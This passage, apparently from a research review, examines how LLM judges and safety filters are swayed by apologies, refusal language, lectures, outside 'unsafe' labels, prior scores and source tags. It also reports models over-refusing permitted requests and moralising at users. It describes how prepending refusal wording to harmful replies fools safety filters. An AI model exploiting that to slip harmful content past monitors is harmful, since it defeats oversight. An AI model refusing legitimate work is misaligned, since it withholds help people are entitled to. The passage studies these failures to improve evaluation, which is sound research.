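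Danger framing sometimes made a judge more lenient. The lecture changed nine of Qwen-Plus's verdicts, all from unsafe to safe, and this was the only shift in the reverse test that remained significant for a model judge after correction. A lecture may make a refusal more obvious. Naming dangerous subjects moved seven of Llama Guard 4's verdicts to safe and one to unsafe. Some of the few changes towards unsafe may have been correct. Human checking found that ten of the supposed refusals whose verdicts had flipped contained usable harmful material, often inside role-play.

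This is good evidence against the simplest form of harm-label bias, in which alarming words alone make a judge condemn a text. The refusals were nearly all harmless, and adding words about violence and weapons hardly changed the judges' verdicts.

This is much weaker evidence about harm labels themselves. A harm label is a claim that the *response* is dangerous, whereas the lecture was a claim that the *request* was. A judge can agree completely with the lecture and still rule the refusal safe, because declining a dangerous request is safe. The judges were given the request, so the lecture added no information. The lecture was also part of the reply and did not come from an outside filter that might have had information the judge lacked.

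The refusals were easy cases too, because most of the judges were told that a reply that only refuses or moralises is not unsafe. A harder test would take a helpful, harmless answer about medicine doses or picking a lock and add a warning that the answer itself is dangerous. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

Other judges have been less reliable on replies that discuss risk. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), small judges scored how dangerous replies were from 0 to 3, and their false-alarm rates were 24% to 50% when compared with human labels on 194 replies. Their main error was to class safe refusals as dangerous when the refusals acknowledged a risk but declined to give harmful advice. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 500 replies from audio models, where a judge flagged safe replies because of their topic and human annotators did not. Neither study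 retested the replies with the risk language removed, so the language may not be the cause. But even a 24% false-alarm rate is far above anything in the table, so it would be unwise to assume that a small or poorly instructed judge is as little affected by risk language as the seven judges there.

### Apologies as a learned sign of safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the apology effect to a correlation in the judges' training data. Models usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so apologies accompany safe responses. A judge that learned to treat an apology as a sign of safety would do well on such data, and would make mistakes only when harmful text followed the apology.

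Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for this correlation in two datasets that developers use to train safety filters. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 responses refused a harmful request, and not one of them had the label "harmful". Of the 10,635 responses that complied, 78% had it. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label, or 0.6%. Refusals make up 87% of GR-Train's harmless responses to harmful requests and 0.55% of the harmful ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of

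$$\frac{19{,}636 / 22{,}469}{114 / 20{,}605} \approx 158$$

in favour of harmlessness. Seeing a refusal in these data is far stronger evidence than the invented flagger's ratio of 8, and a filter trained on them meets almost no examples in which relying on it would be a mistake.

Feng and colleagues then added refusal language to harmful responses and compared its effect with that of control sentences. For each of the three filters trained on the two datasets, refusal language changed the verdict on at least 10 more responses per 100 than the controls did. For two filters trained on a different dataset, Aegis2, the difference was at most 1.4. One control, a neutral remark that the topic involved safety considerations, changed fewer than 5% of verdicts for every filter, so general talk of safety seems to matter much less than refusal language.

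Mistaking responses for refusals does not fully explain why the filters changed their verdicts. Five of the filters also label whether a response is a refusal. When the added language changed their verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal label changed too in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the filter.

The comparison between datasets supports the explanation, but the filters also differ in size and underlying model, so it can't separate the effect of the dataset from the effects of those differences. It is also unclear why Aegis2 should protect a filter. Its developers added 5,200 safe responses that explain a harm, redirect the user or offer other help. These give a filter more ways to recognise a safe response, but they don't include the harmful responses beginning with a refusal that would teach it not to rely on refusals.

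*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that LLM judges mark down hedged wording in factual answers, while human accuracy hardly changes (87.3% without hedging and 87.0% with it). If hedges tend to accompany wrong answers in training data, the same mechanism would explain why caveats about certainty hurt an answer judged for accuracy, while safety caveats help one judged for safety.

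The best causal evidence comes from models that answer requests, not from judges. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 safety examples and varied only the form of the responses. Stock refusals taught Llama 3.1 8B to react to alarming words. After training on responses that opened with a stock refusal and then explained it, the model answered 39% of one set of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 71% after training on the explanations alone. Both versions complied with at most 6% of plainly harmful requests.

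In one control condition, however, every explanation opened with a line thanking the user for asking, and the model answered only 44% of the same harmless questions. Repeating almost any fixed phrase therefore seems to make a model rely more on surface features, even if the phrase is unrelated to safety.

### What would refute the explanation

Some results already fit this explanation poorly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three of their cues, the apology, the cited source and the closing offer of further help, because they expected safe responses to contain them. Only the apology worked as predicted. Most judges chose responses less often when they cited a source, and the offer of help never changed win rates by more than 2 points.

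A defender could reply that harmful responses also end with offers of help, so the offer carries little information. Counting such offers, as Feng and colleagues counted refusals, would test that reply. The explanation predicts that a cue's effect on a judge grows with the cue's likelihood ratio in that judge's training data. A high ratio with no effect would count against it, as would a ratio near 1 with a large effect. Command R is an obvious model to check, because if its training data link apologies with safety as other models' data do, the correlation can't be all that determines how a judge reacts.

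*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified how 16 recent models refuse harmful requests. The refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moral, and the models softened them more by suggesting safer alternatives than by being polite. A judge that had learned from such refusals should treat moralising as a sign of safety. Qwen-Plus did so when a lecture followed a refusal, but Llama Guard 4 became stricter when a warning followed harmful content. Llama Guard 4 may have treated the warning as evidence that the content was harmful. Or it may have learned a narrower correlation between moralising and safety, since a warning that a reply's information is dangerous also indicates that the reply contains such information, unlike a refusal.

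Retraining would be the most decisive test. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) retrained models that score responses by human preference, looking at five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They found imbalances in the original training data. For example, when only one of two answers was in list form, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They then added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%.

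A researcher could test the explanation for apologies by training the same judge twice, once on ordinary data and once on data in which apologies are equally common in harmful and harmless responses. If the judge trained on balanced data preferred apologetic copies as strongly as the other judge did, the explanation would be wrong. If the preference disappeared, the researcher could then check whether that judge still recognised real refusals. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it would. They switched off a small share of the internal components of seven filters, which cut failures caused by refusal language by 79%. The score for recognising genuine refusals changed by at most 2.1 points in the five filters that report refusals.

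## Refusals that cite harm, rated by models and by people

A judge that rules only on safety should pass a genuine refusal, but one that picks the better of two responses must also decide how much the refusal is worth to the person who asked. An ethical refusal declines a request on grounds of harm, law or morality, so it often tells users that what they asked for is wrong. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested whether model judges rate such refusals more favourably than people do.

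### The Chatbot Arena comparison

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user enters a prompt, reads responses from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch took 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs using the standard instructions from the MT-Bench study.

The responses were sorted by a classifier that Pasch had built for a companion study of the same votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). The classifier is a small language model trained on most of a set of 3,500 responses that one annotator had labelled by hand, and it labelled 88% of the rest correctly. A response counts as a *refusal* if it withholds what the user asked for, even if it explains why or suggests something else. It counts as a disclaimer if it raises a concern but still attempts the task. Either can be ethical or technical.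 A technical refusal gives inability as the reason, for instance that the model cannot look up today's gold price.

The results for the "ethical" category cover refusals of ethically sensitive requests in general, including some that never mention harm. In the companion study's example, the reply to a question about hacking a computer is only "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request".

The table gives wins, ties and losses in percent.

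| Response | Number | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36 / 31 / 33 | 46 / 9 / 44 | 50 / 3 / 47 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38 / 28 / 34 | 46 / 8 / 46 | 49 / 2 / 49 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30 / 31 / 39 | 43 / 9 / 48 | 44 / 3 / 53 |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8 / 41 / 51 | 31 / 19 / 50 | 27 / 15 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16 / 39 / 46 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 24 / 9 / 66 |

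Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3. Pasch calls this difference a *moderation bias*.

The nearly fourfold difference in wins partly reflects how seldom the judges declared a tie. Ethical refusals lost almost exactly as often with GPT-4o as with users. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals scored 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama 3. The gap from users is then 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama 3, compared with 23 and 19 when only wins count.

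On the same measure, technical refusals scored no higher with the models (34% with GPT-4o and 28.5% with Llama 3) than with users (35.5%). This helps rule out random or position-based choices as the explanation, because a judge that chose that way in some pairs would pull the scores for both kinds of refusal towards 50%.

### What remains after adjusting for length

Refusals tend to be short, and some of them faced another refusal. Pasch therefore fitted a regression for each evaluator:

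$$\text{win} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k\,\text{type}_k + \gamma\,\text{length} + \delta\,\text{similarity} + \text{(the same for the opponent)} + \varepsilon$$

Here *similarity* measures how closely the response matches the prompt in meaning, and $\beta_k$ is the change in the chance of winning, compared with an ordinary answer, for a response of type $k$. The estimates in percentage points are:

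| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9 | −6 | −12 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more. Ties do not explain this. Pasch fitted the same regression to losses. Combining the results for wins and losses, with a tie again counted as half a win, gives an ethical refusal a penalty of 30 points with users, 9 with GPT-4o and 20 with Llama 3.

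All of these numbers are penalties, meaning that both judges still preferred ordinary answers to refusals. "Rewarding refusals" can therefore only mean penalising them less than users do. The companion study found that ethical refusals won 4% of users' votes when compared only with ordinary answers. Pasch gives no matching figure for the judges.

The model judges gave ethical disclaimers no bonus either. GPT-4o rated them about as users did, and Llama 3 rated them lower. This counts against the idea that model judges favor any show of moral concern. The apology effect also explains the bonus poorly, since technical refusals often open with "I'm sorry" too.

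The effect on an ordinary leaderboard would be small. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses, so a 12-point gap on them moves the average win rate by about 0.3 points. The effect would be larger on a benchmark with many sensitive prompts, and for models that refuse often. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that proprietary models refuse more than open-source ones, so a judge as lenient toward refusals as GPT-4o would slightly raise the scores of proprietary models. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that, in training, such preferences determine whether a model learns to decline sensitive requests or to answer them.

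### Why judges and users might differ

Pasch's explanation is safety training. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model may apply the same standard when it grades another model's response.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They had GPT-4o and five reward models (models that score responses during training) score five ready-made responses to innocent-looking queries. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance, and the researchers varied the user's stated motive. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to offend people. When the motive was malicious, most of the scorers switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusals. But on requests that looked harmful from the start, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever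 the motive, so safety training evidently doesn't give models a common standard. Pasch did not observe how either judge was trained. Comparing two judges that differ only in safety training would be a much better test.

Alternatively, the judges may have interpreted the task differently. Arena voters wrote the prompts themselves and wanted results, whereas the judges were grading other people's exchanges. People might also be more forgiving of refusals when grading someone else's exchange, and an experimenter could test this by having someone other than the original user vote.

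A judge's instructions can also define what counts as a good response. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a rubric for dangerous requests in which refusing is the correct behaviour. By contrast, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to discourage refusals of harmless prompts, with a severity scale that places scolding the user at the worst end. Pasch's judges had general instructions, so they had to decide how much a refusal should count.

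Or the users may have wanted what the model refused to give them. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at arena votes where a moderation tool flagged one response as toxic and passed the other, which was often a refusal. Voters chose the flagged response 51% of the time and the other one 28% of the time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests.

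If most of the refused requests were harmless, that explanation is incomplete. In Pasch's companion study, OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of votes on these prompts and 11% on the flagged ones, so users disliked them in both cases. However, *EvalTree* warns that the tool may miss a good deal of toxic text, so some of the unflagged prompts may not have been harmless.

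The gap between model and human ratings also depends on which people are rating. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), arena votes barely favour responses that are less harmful or that raise ethical considerations, unlike the ratings in two other collections. In the human preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), refusing hardly distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones. GPT-4o might show little or no moderation bias when compared with those raters.

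Safety training, a difference in task, and users' wish for the refused content would each produce the win rates that Pasch found, and more than one may contribute. A breakdown of the judges' verdicts by how harmful the request was would help most to separate these explanations, but Pasch reports that breakdown only for users.

### The gap does not show who is right

Pasch makes no claim about whether users or judges rate refusals correctly. A refusal should usually beat an answer that gives real help with a crime, and lose to a good answer to a harmless question. Of the 2,655 ethical refusals, 796 (30%) responded to flagged prompts. A judge that preferred the refusal on all of those prompts and no others would have given refusals a win rate of 30%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 31%. There is no evidence that GPT-4o did this, and in some pairs both models refused. A judge could reach about the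 same win rate without making any mistakes, or by favouring refusals at random.

Users' votes are a doubtful standard here. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations, meaning made-up answers, than with refusals to answer. The 480 participants in the study by Zheng, Hu and colleagues preferred full compliance even when playing a user with a malicious motive. (The researchers had screened every response for harmful content, so this was not approval of actual harm.)

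Refusals can also be wrong. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without legitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience, but still declined. A judge that favours refusals would help entrench that behaviour.

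Lyu and Rahmani label training data with a ranking that makes the standard explicit. From best to worst, the categories are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. People could dispute that order, but it makes the value of a refusal depend on the request. Applying the ranking to Pasch's pairs would separate the refusals that GPT-4o was right to prefer from the rest.

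### Refusals that blame the user

Refusals have changed since Pasch's data. Li and colleagues tested 16 models, which mostly refused in strongly moral terms, and recorded the reason given in each refusal. Across 200 harmful prompts per model, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics or the law, which puts the fault in the request. Another 6% cited the model's own rules, 1% cited a lack of ability, and 23% contained no reason. The models varied widely. 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals contained an ethical reason, while 92% of GPT-4o's contained no reason.

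OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 apologised in 0% to 4%. Even on suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude, around 40% of refusals presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong.

It is hard to predict how users would vote on refusals of this kind. In the arena data, longer ethical refusals won more often, with 9 more wins per 100 for one standard deviation of extra length. Participants in the study by Zheng, Hu and colleagues also preferred an explained refusal to a flat one. But they preferred vague, general information without an explicit refusal to either, although the reward models often ranked it below every other kind of refusal. An explanation that amounts to a reproach may please nobody, but Li and colleagues did not test users' reactions.

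It also seems that nobody has tested whether *judges* favour a refusal because it blames the user. A simple experiment would be to take one refusal, change only the reason ("because this request is harmful", "because my provider's rules forbid it" or "because I lack the tools"), and have judges and people compare each version with the same ordinary answer. If the harm version did better than the rules version with judges but not with people, the wording about harm would be responsible for the difference, which Pasch's categories cannot show.

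Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users sent another message after a refusal, rather than how they voted. The study used chat logs from 15 deployed models and compared conversations in which the same model had refused or answered nearly identical opening prompts. Estimates were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of these, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal, and the other six showed no clear effect.

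The apparent penalty for refusals by one model, Koala-13B, fell from 21 points to 3 after adjusting for the prompt, because people who send risky prompts often leave early whether or not the model refuses. The arena votes have no such adjustment, but this affects the size of the users' penalty more than the gap between users and judges, since both saw the same pairs. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request, so at least some people wanted the refused content.

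### Whether newer judges show the gap

Pasch's comparison used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are now old, and there seems to be no published rerun with newer judges. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges for 12 biases, none of which concerns refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to Pasch's comparison, because GPT-5.1 and human annotators rate the same responses to 200 prompts. But those prompts come from tests of over-refusal, and the raters check whether a model wrongly refused a benign request. Agreement between them wouldn't show how GPT-5.1 or the annotators judge refusals of harmful requests.

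Newer judges may also have instructions that Pasch's did not. In *WildReward* (2026), a pipeline that learns from users' feedback, a model first sorts refusals into justified and false ones according to whether the request was harmful. A judge told to do this could rate refusals of dangerous requests higher than users do, and needless refusals just as low. A rerun would have to report the two groups separately to detect this difference, because the average could match GPT-4o's.

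## Flags, earlier verdicts and source tags attached from outside

The writer of a response controls its apologies and refusals, but other people and programs can attach labels to it before a judge reads it. A moderation filter may mark it "unsafe", an earlier judge's score may stay in the record when it is judged again, and a header may name its author. Such labels may contain information that the text doesn't reveal, but in most of the experiments so far researchers invented them or chose them at random, so ignoring them would not have made a judge less accurate.

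### "Unsafe" labels from other reviewers

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports the most direct test of how a harm label given without reasons affects judgments of unchanged text. Six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters judged 200 items from each of six safety datasets. The items included users' questions, exchanges between a user and a model, and descriptions of everyday acts. Each model then judged the same item again after reading one line from each of six invented colleagues. In the main condition, all six colleagues chose the wrong answer and gave no reason ("My current choice is A", where A meant unsafe). In the control condition, all six abstained.

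One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models labelled it safe at first but switched to unsafe after the colleagues called it unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B still rated the harm at 0 out of 10 after changing its verdict, so it seems to have copied their answer rather than found a danger in the question.

The table gives the share of harmless items that the models ruled unsafe.

| Condition | Average model | Majority vote of the six |
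|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Colleagues abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Colleagues choose "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Asking the models again when their colleagues had abstained raised false alarms by 20 points, so the label accounts for the other 31 of the 51 points between the top and bottom rows. The majority vote did not prevent this because every model read the same message. Five models that always flag and a sixth that flags a quarter of harmless items would produce exactly the figures in the bottom row. The real panel may have been close to that, since Qwen2.5 32B changed little and some of the others flagged most harmless items even when the colleagues abstained.

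The labels pushed models towards "unsafe" much more than towards "safe". When the colleagues disagreed with a model's control verdict, the model switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and to "safe" 16.8% of the time. A judge might reasonably lean towards caution on a borderline item, but "unsafe" was also option A in the published example. If it always came first, a general preference for A would have widened the gap. The models also differed a good deal, and Qwen2.5 7B followed the colleagues readily in both directions.

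On items this plain, the changed verdicts are hard to explain as anything but harm-label bias. Six agreeing opinions can be strong evidence. If each colleague were twice as likely to choose "unsafe" for a harmful item as for a harmless one, and they erred independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be $2^6 = 64$. But that would raise a 0.1% chance that the fish question is harmful to only 6%. The colleagues had also read the same question as the judge, so their labels were weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

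A single filter's flag would probably have a smaller effect. In a test of four of the models on two datasets, one colleague choosing "unsafe" raised the flip rate by about 12 points over the control, while six colleagues raised it to 96%.

Judges can also change a ruling when a reviewer disputes it. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that models reclassified harmless posts as hateful when told, falsely, that an annotator disagreed, and that most models made this change more readily than the change from hateful to harmless.

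In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), judges decided whether an answer was correct and then saw random verdicts from invented peers, with empty reasons. Of the 458 verdicts that changed, 410 (89.5%) moved towards the peer majority. This figure may overstate the peers' influence, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so more than nine in ten panels had a majority for "correct". Judges that became more lenient the second time, regardless of the peers, would have produced much the same pattern.

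No published experiment seems to have attached a filter's "harmful" mark, or a notice such as "reported by users as offensive", to fixed model responses and compared it with a neutral notice. Hu and Qu's experiment with colleagues' opinions comes closest, but a judge might treat an official notice differently. When a single "senior authority" gave the wrong label in that experiment, the effect varied widely between models.

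### Low scores from an earlier round

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even a random one, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% when the wheel had shown 10 and 45% when it had shown 65. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier judge's score has a similar effect on a later judge.

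GPT-5.2 wrote 20 competent but unexceptional answers, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the anchored condition, the prompt also contained an attempt number, a note that the answer was a revision, and a "prior score" drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. The answers were the same in every condition. The researchers made 192,000 calls, 100 for each combination of judge, answer, condition and temperature.

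The table shows how the anchored condition changed the judges' scores, and how many more or fewer answers in 100 they passed.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3 |
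| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, and only Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. A small change in the average can still matter near the pass mark. Gemma 2 lowered its scores by only 0.07 points but passed 6 fewer answers in 100. Scores for code reviews fell by just 0.05 points on average, while scores for the other three kinds of answer fell by about 0.3. This may be because judges can check more for themselves when they are given code.

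GPT-4.1 marked one creative-writing answer down when it was shown a failing prior score, but no more after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. Its average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with only the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The chance that its score began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and barely changed between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like response, because the judge reacts to the presence of a failing score and barely to its size. A judge that treats the prior score as evidence should mark the answer down more after a 1.0.

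GPT-4.1 did show a dose effect on one of the summaries, where its score rose by 0.27 for every extra point of prior score. A straight line fitted to those results gives a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9. The score without metadata was also 4.2. A nearly passing prior score therefore had almost no effect, while a very low one lowered the score by about 0.8 points, much as the wheel of fortune shifted people's guesses.

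Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would have raised the verdicts. The metadata also included an attempt number, which may have had its own effect. The prior score belonged to an earlier draft, so even a genuine 2.0 would have been weak evidence about the revised answer. That makes a fall of 0.7 points harder to justify.

Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore the metadata removed the dose effect but did not reduce the average fall in the summary's score, which was 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking for a criterion-by-criterion analysis increased the fall to 0.63 points.

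### Wrong labels on 441 messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels from a commercial system that checks messaging campaigns. People had classified 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had agreed with them on 219 messages and disagreed on 222. GPT-4.1 then judged each message with and without metadata that included an earlier label.

| Messages | Earlier label | Correct without it | Correct with it |
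|---|---|---|---|
| 222 that the classifier got wrong | The classifier's wrong label | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| 219 that the classifier got right | A wrong label chosen at random | 76.3% | 68.5% |

The wrong label roughly halved the number of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 48 to 25. The revision note alone had no such effect (23.0% corrected). Without a label, GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of the other 219 messages correctly. When the wrong label was added, 17 of those verdicts (10.2%, interval 5.9% to 15.1%) changed to match it. Under Lukassen and colleagues' five-point rule, this change would count as a bias only if GPT-4.1's noise floor on these messages were below about 1%, and the study does not report that noise floor.

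It may have been reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the label some weight. Without any label, it judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the classifier's 219. A judge given evidence that the classifier is at least as accurate has some reason to use its labels. Every label in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment could measure only the errors that using the labels caused. If GPT-4.1 had seen the classifier's real labels on all 441 messages, it might have gained as much accuracy where they were right as it lost where they were wrong.

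The experiment also can't show that a label makes a judge call a harmless message prohibited. The second group had 119 drifting messages, 100 prohibited ones and no compliant ones. Any compliant messages in the sample must therefore have been in the first group, where each would have carried a false label of "drifting" or "prohibited". Results for those messages would come very close to testing for harm-label bias, but the published results don't separate them from the rest.

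An instruction to disregard the metadata worked better here than it had with the summary. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the second group was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, and 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to that label. The instruction can apparently work in one setting and fail in another, even with the same judge.

### Labels on other cases

Labels on earlier cases can also influence a judge's verdict on a new one. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided on requests after reading three past cases with recorded outcomes. Changing those outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised a DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39 percentage points across nine public policies. The effect was about as large on requests with a fairly clear answer as on close calls, whereas response order mostly changes close calls. On a set of fictional policies, the same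 change raised Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 31 points.

Recorded outcomes swayed four of the seven models. The study detected no effect for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, though opposite shifts on different requests could have cancelled out. Both are much newer than the judges in Hu and Qu's main test, so today's strongest models may resist "unsafe" labels better than those judges did. Past decisions are also a reasonable guide to how an organisation applies its policy, so a model that follows them is not necessarily biased.

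*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's instructions. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, read four examples with their verdicts and then decided whether each of 200 fixed answers to questions about videos matched the reference answer. When two of the four examples were acceptances, it accepted 55% or 56% of the answers, while people accepted 56.5%. When three were acceptances, it accepted 86%, but when three were rejections, it still accepted 58%. A second dataset gave the same pattern.

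Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance pushed it further in that direction. The same explanation would fit Hu and Qu's models, which flagged many harmless items on their own and were easy to push towards "unsafe". The explanation is still a guess, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of questions.

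### Tags that name an author or a date

A source tag makes no claim about quality or danger. *The Silent Judge* gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair came two sentences, such as a statement that one response dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The table shows how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the tag named first in each row. (The expert tag appeared only with GPT-4o and the everyday questions.)

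| Tags compared | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Expert or unknown source | +18 | – | – | – |
| Human or unknown source | +7 | +14 | +3 | +6 |
| Human or language model | +4 | +16 | +6 | +22 |

GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was tagged 2025 and 42% when it was tagged 1950. The result could reflect a preference for new answers, a dislike of old ones, or both. A date can be relevant, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is likely to be out of date, but the judge could read the explanation itself, and a story isn't worse for being old. With 100 pairs, differences of 3 or 4 points may be due to chance.

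Tags can also change a judge's verdict even when the judge doesn't favour what the tag names. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judges 1,000 pairs of summaries of nearly equal quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one saw no clear winner in 94 of them, the other in 92. The researchers labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as the output of an older extraction program, then swapped the labels. They also tried a badge that carried no information. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the first summary.

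| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Uninformative badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
| Zephyr 7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

All five judges still favoured the first summary after the labels were swapped, although a judge that preferred language models' work should have switched to the second. The presence of labels therefore seems to have mattered more than their wording, perhaps because it brought out a position bias. Tapwal and colleagues instead describe the effect of the unswapped labels as anchoring on the label. The results of an experiment on harm labels could be misread in the same way if the label were never moved to the other response.

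The labels had almost no effect when the judge wrote notes on each summary, with quotations, before giving any scores. Judges using this method declared a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs, with or without labels. When judges analysed the summaries by criterion without fixed notes, ties fell from 71–84% of pairs without labels to 8–22% with them. A tie was usually the right verdict for these pairs, so the results don't show whether the notes would also stop labels from overturning a justified preference.

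Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether an author's stated nationality affects how models rate a statement. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, and each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten attributions. These included no author, "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, and specific AI models. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer.

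Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered all four models' agreement with it. For DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, agreement fell by an average of 6 points across all topics. On international politics it fell by 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. The direction depended on the subject, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a person from China. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the research, gives a fall of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek on topics such as Taiwan, an extreme case well above the average. The summary also recommends putting the same question to a model with and without the source, which would expose this kind of bias in any system that attaches tags.

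### Whether the explanation mentions the tag

The explanations in *The Silent Judge* don't mention the tags, but this is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. The judges had to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, and for the everyday questions the prompt listed correctness and clarity as the criteria. Most verdicts would probably have been the same under either tag, so in most cases there was no influence to report.

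In Germani and Spitale's study, DeepSeek's explanations were sometimes more open about the source's influence. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. An auditor reading that explanation would have easily seen that the author's nationality affected the score. However, the models in this study were rating their agreement with political statements, where an author's nationality may seem more worth mentioning than in a comparison of two answers.

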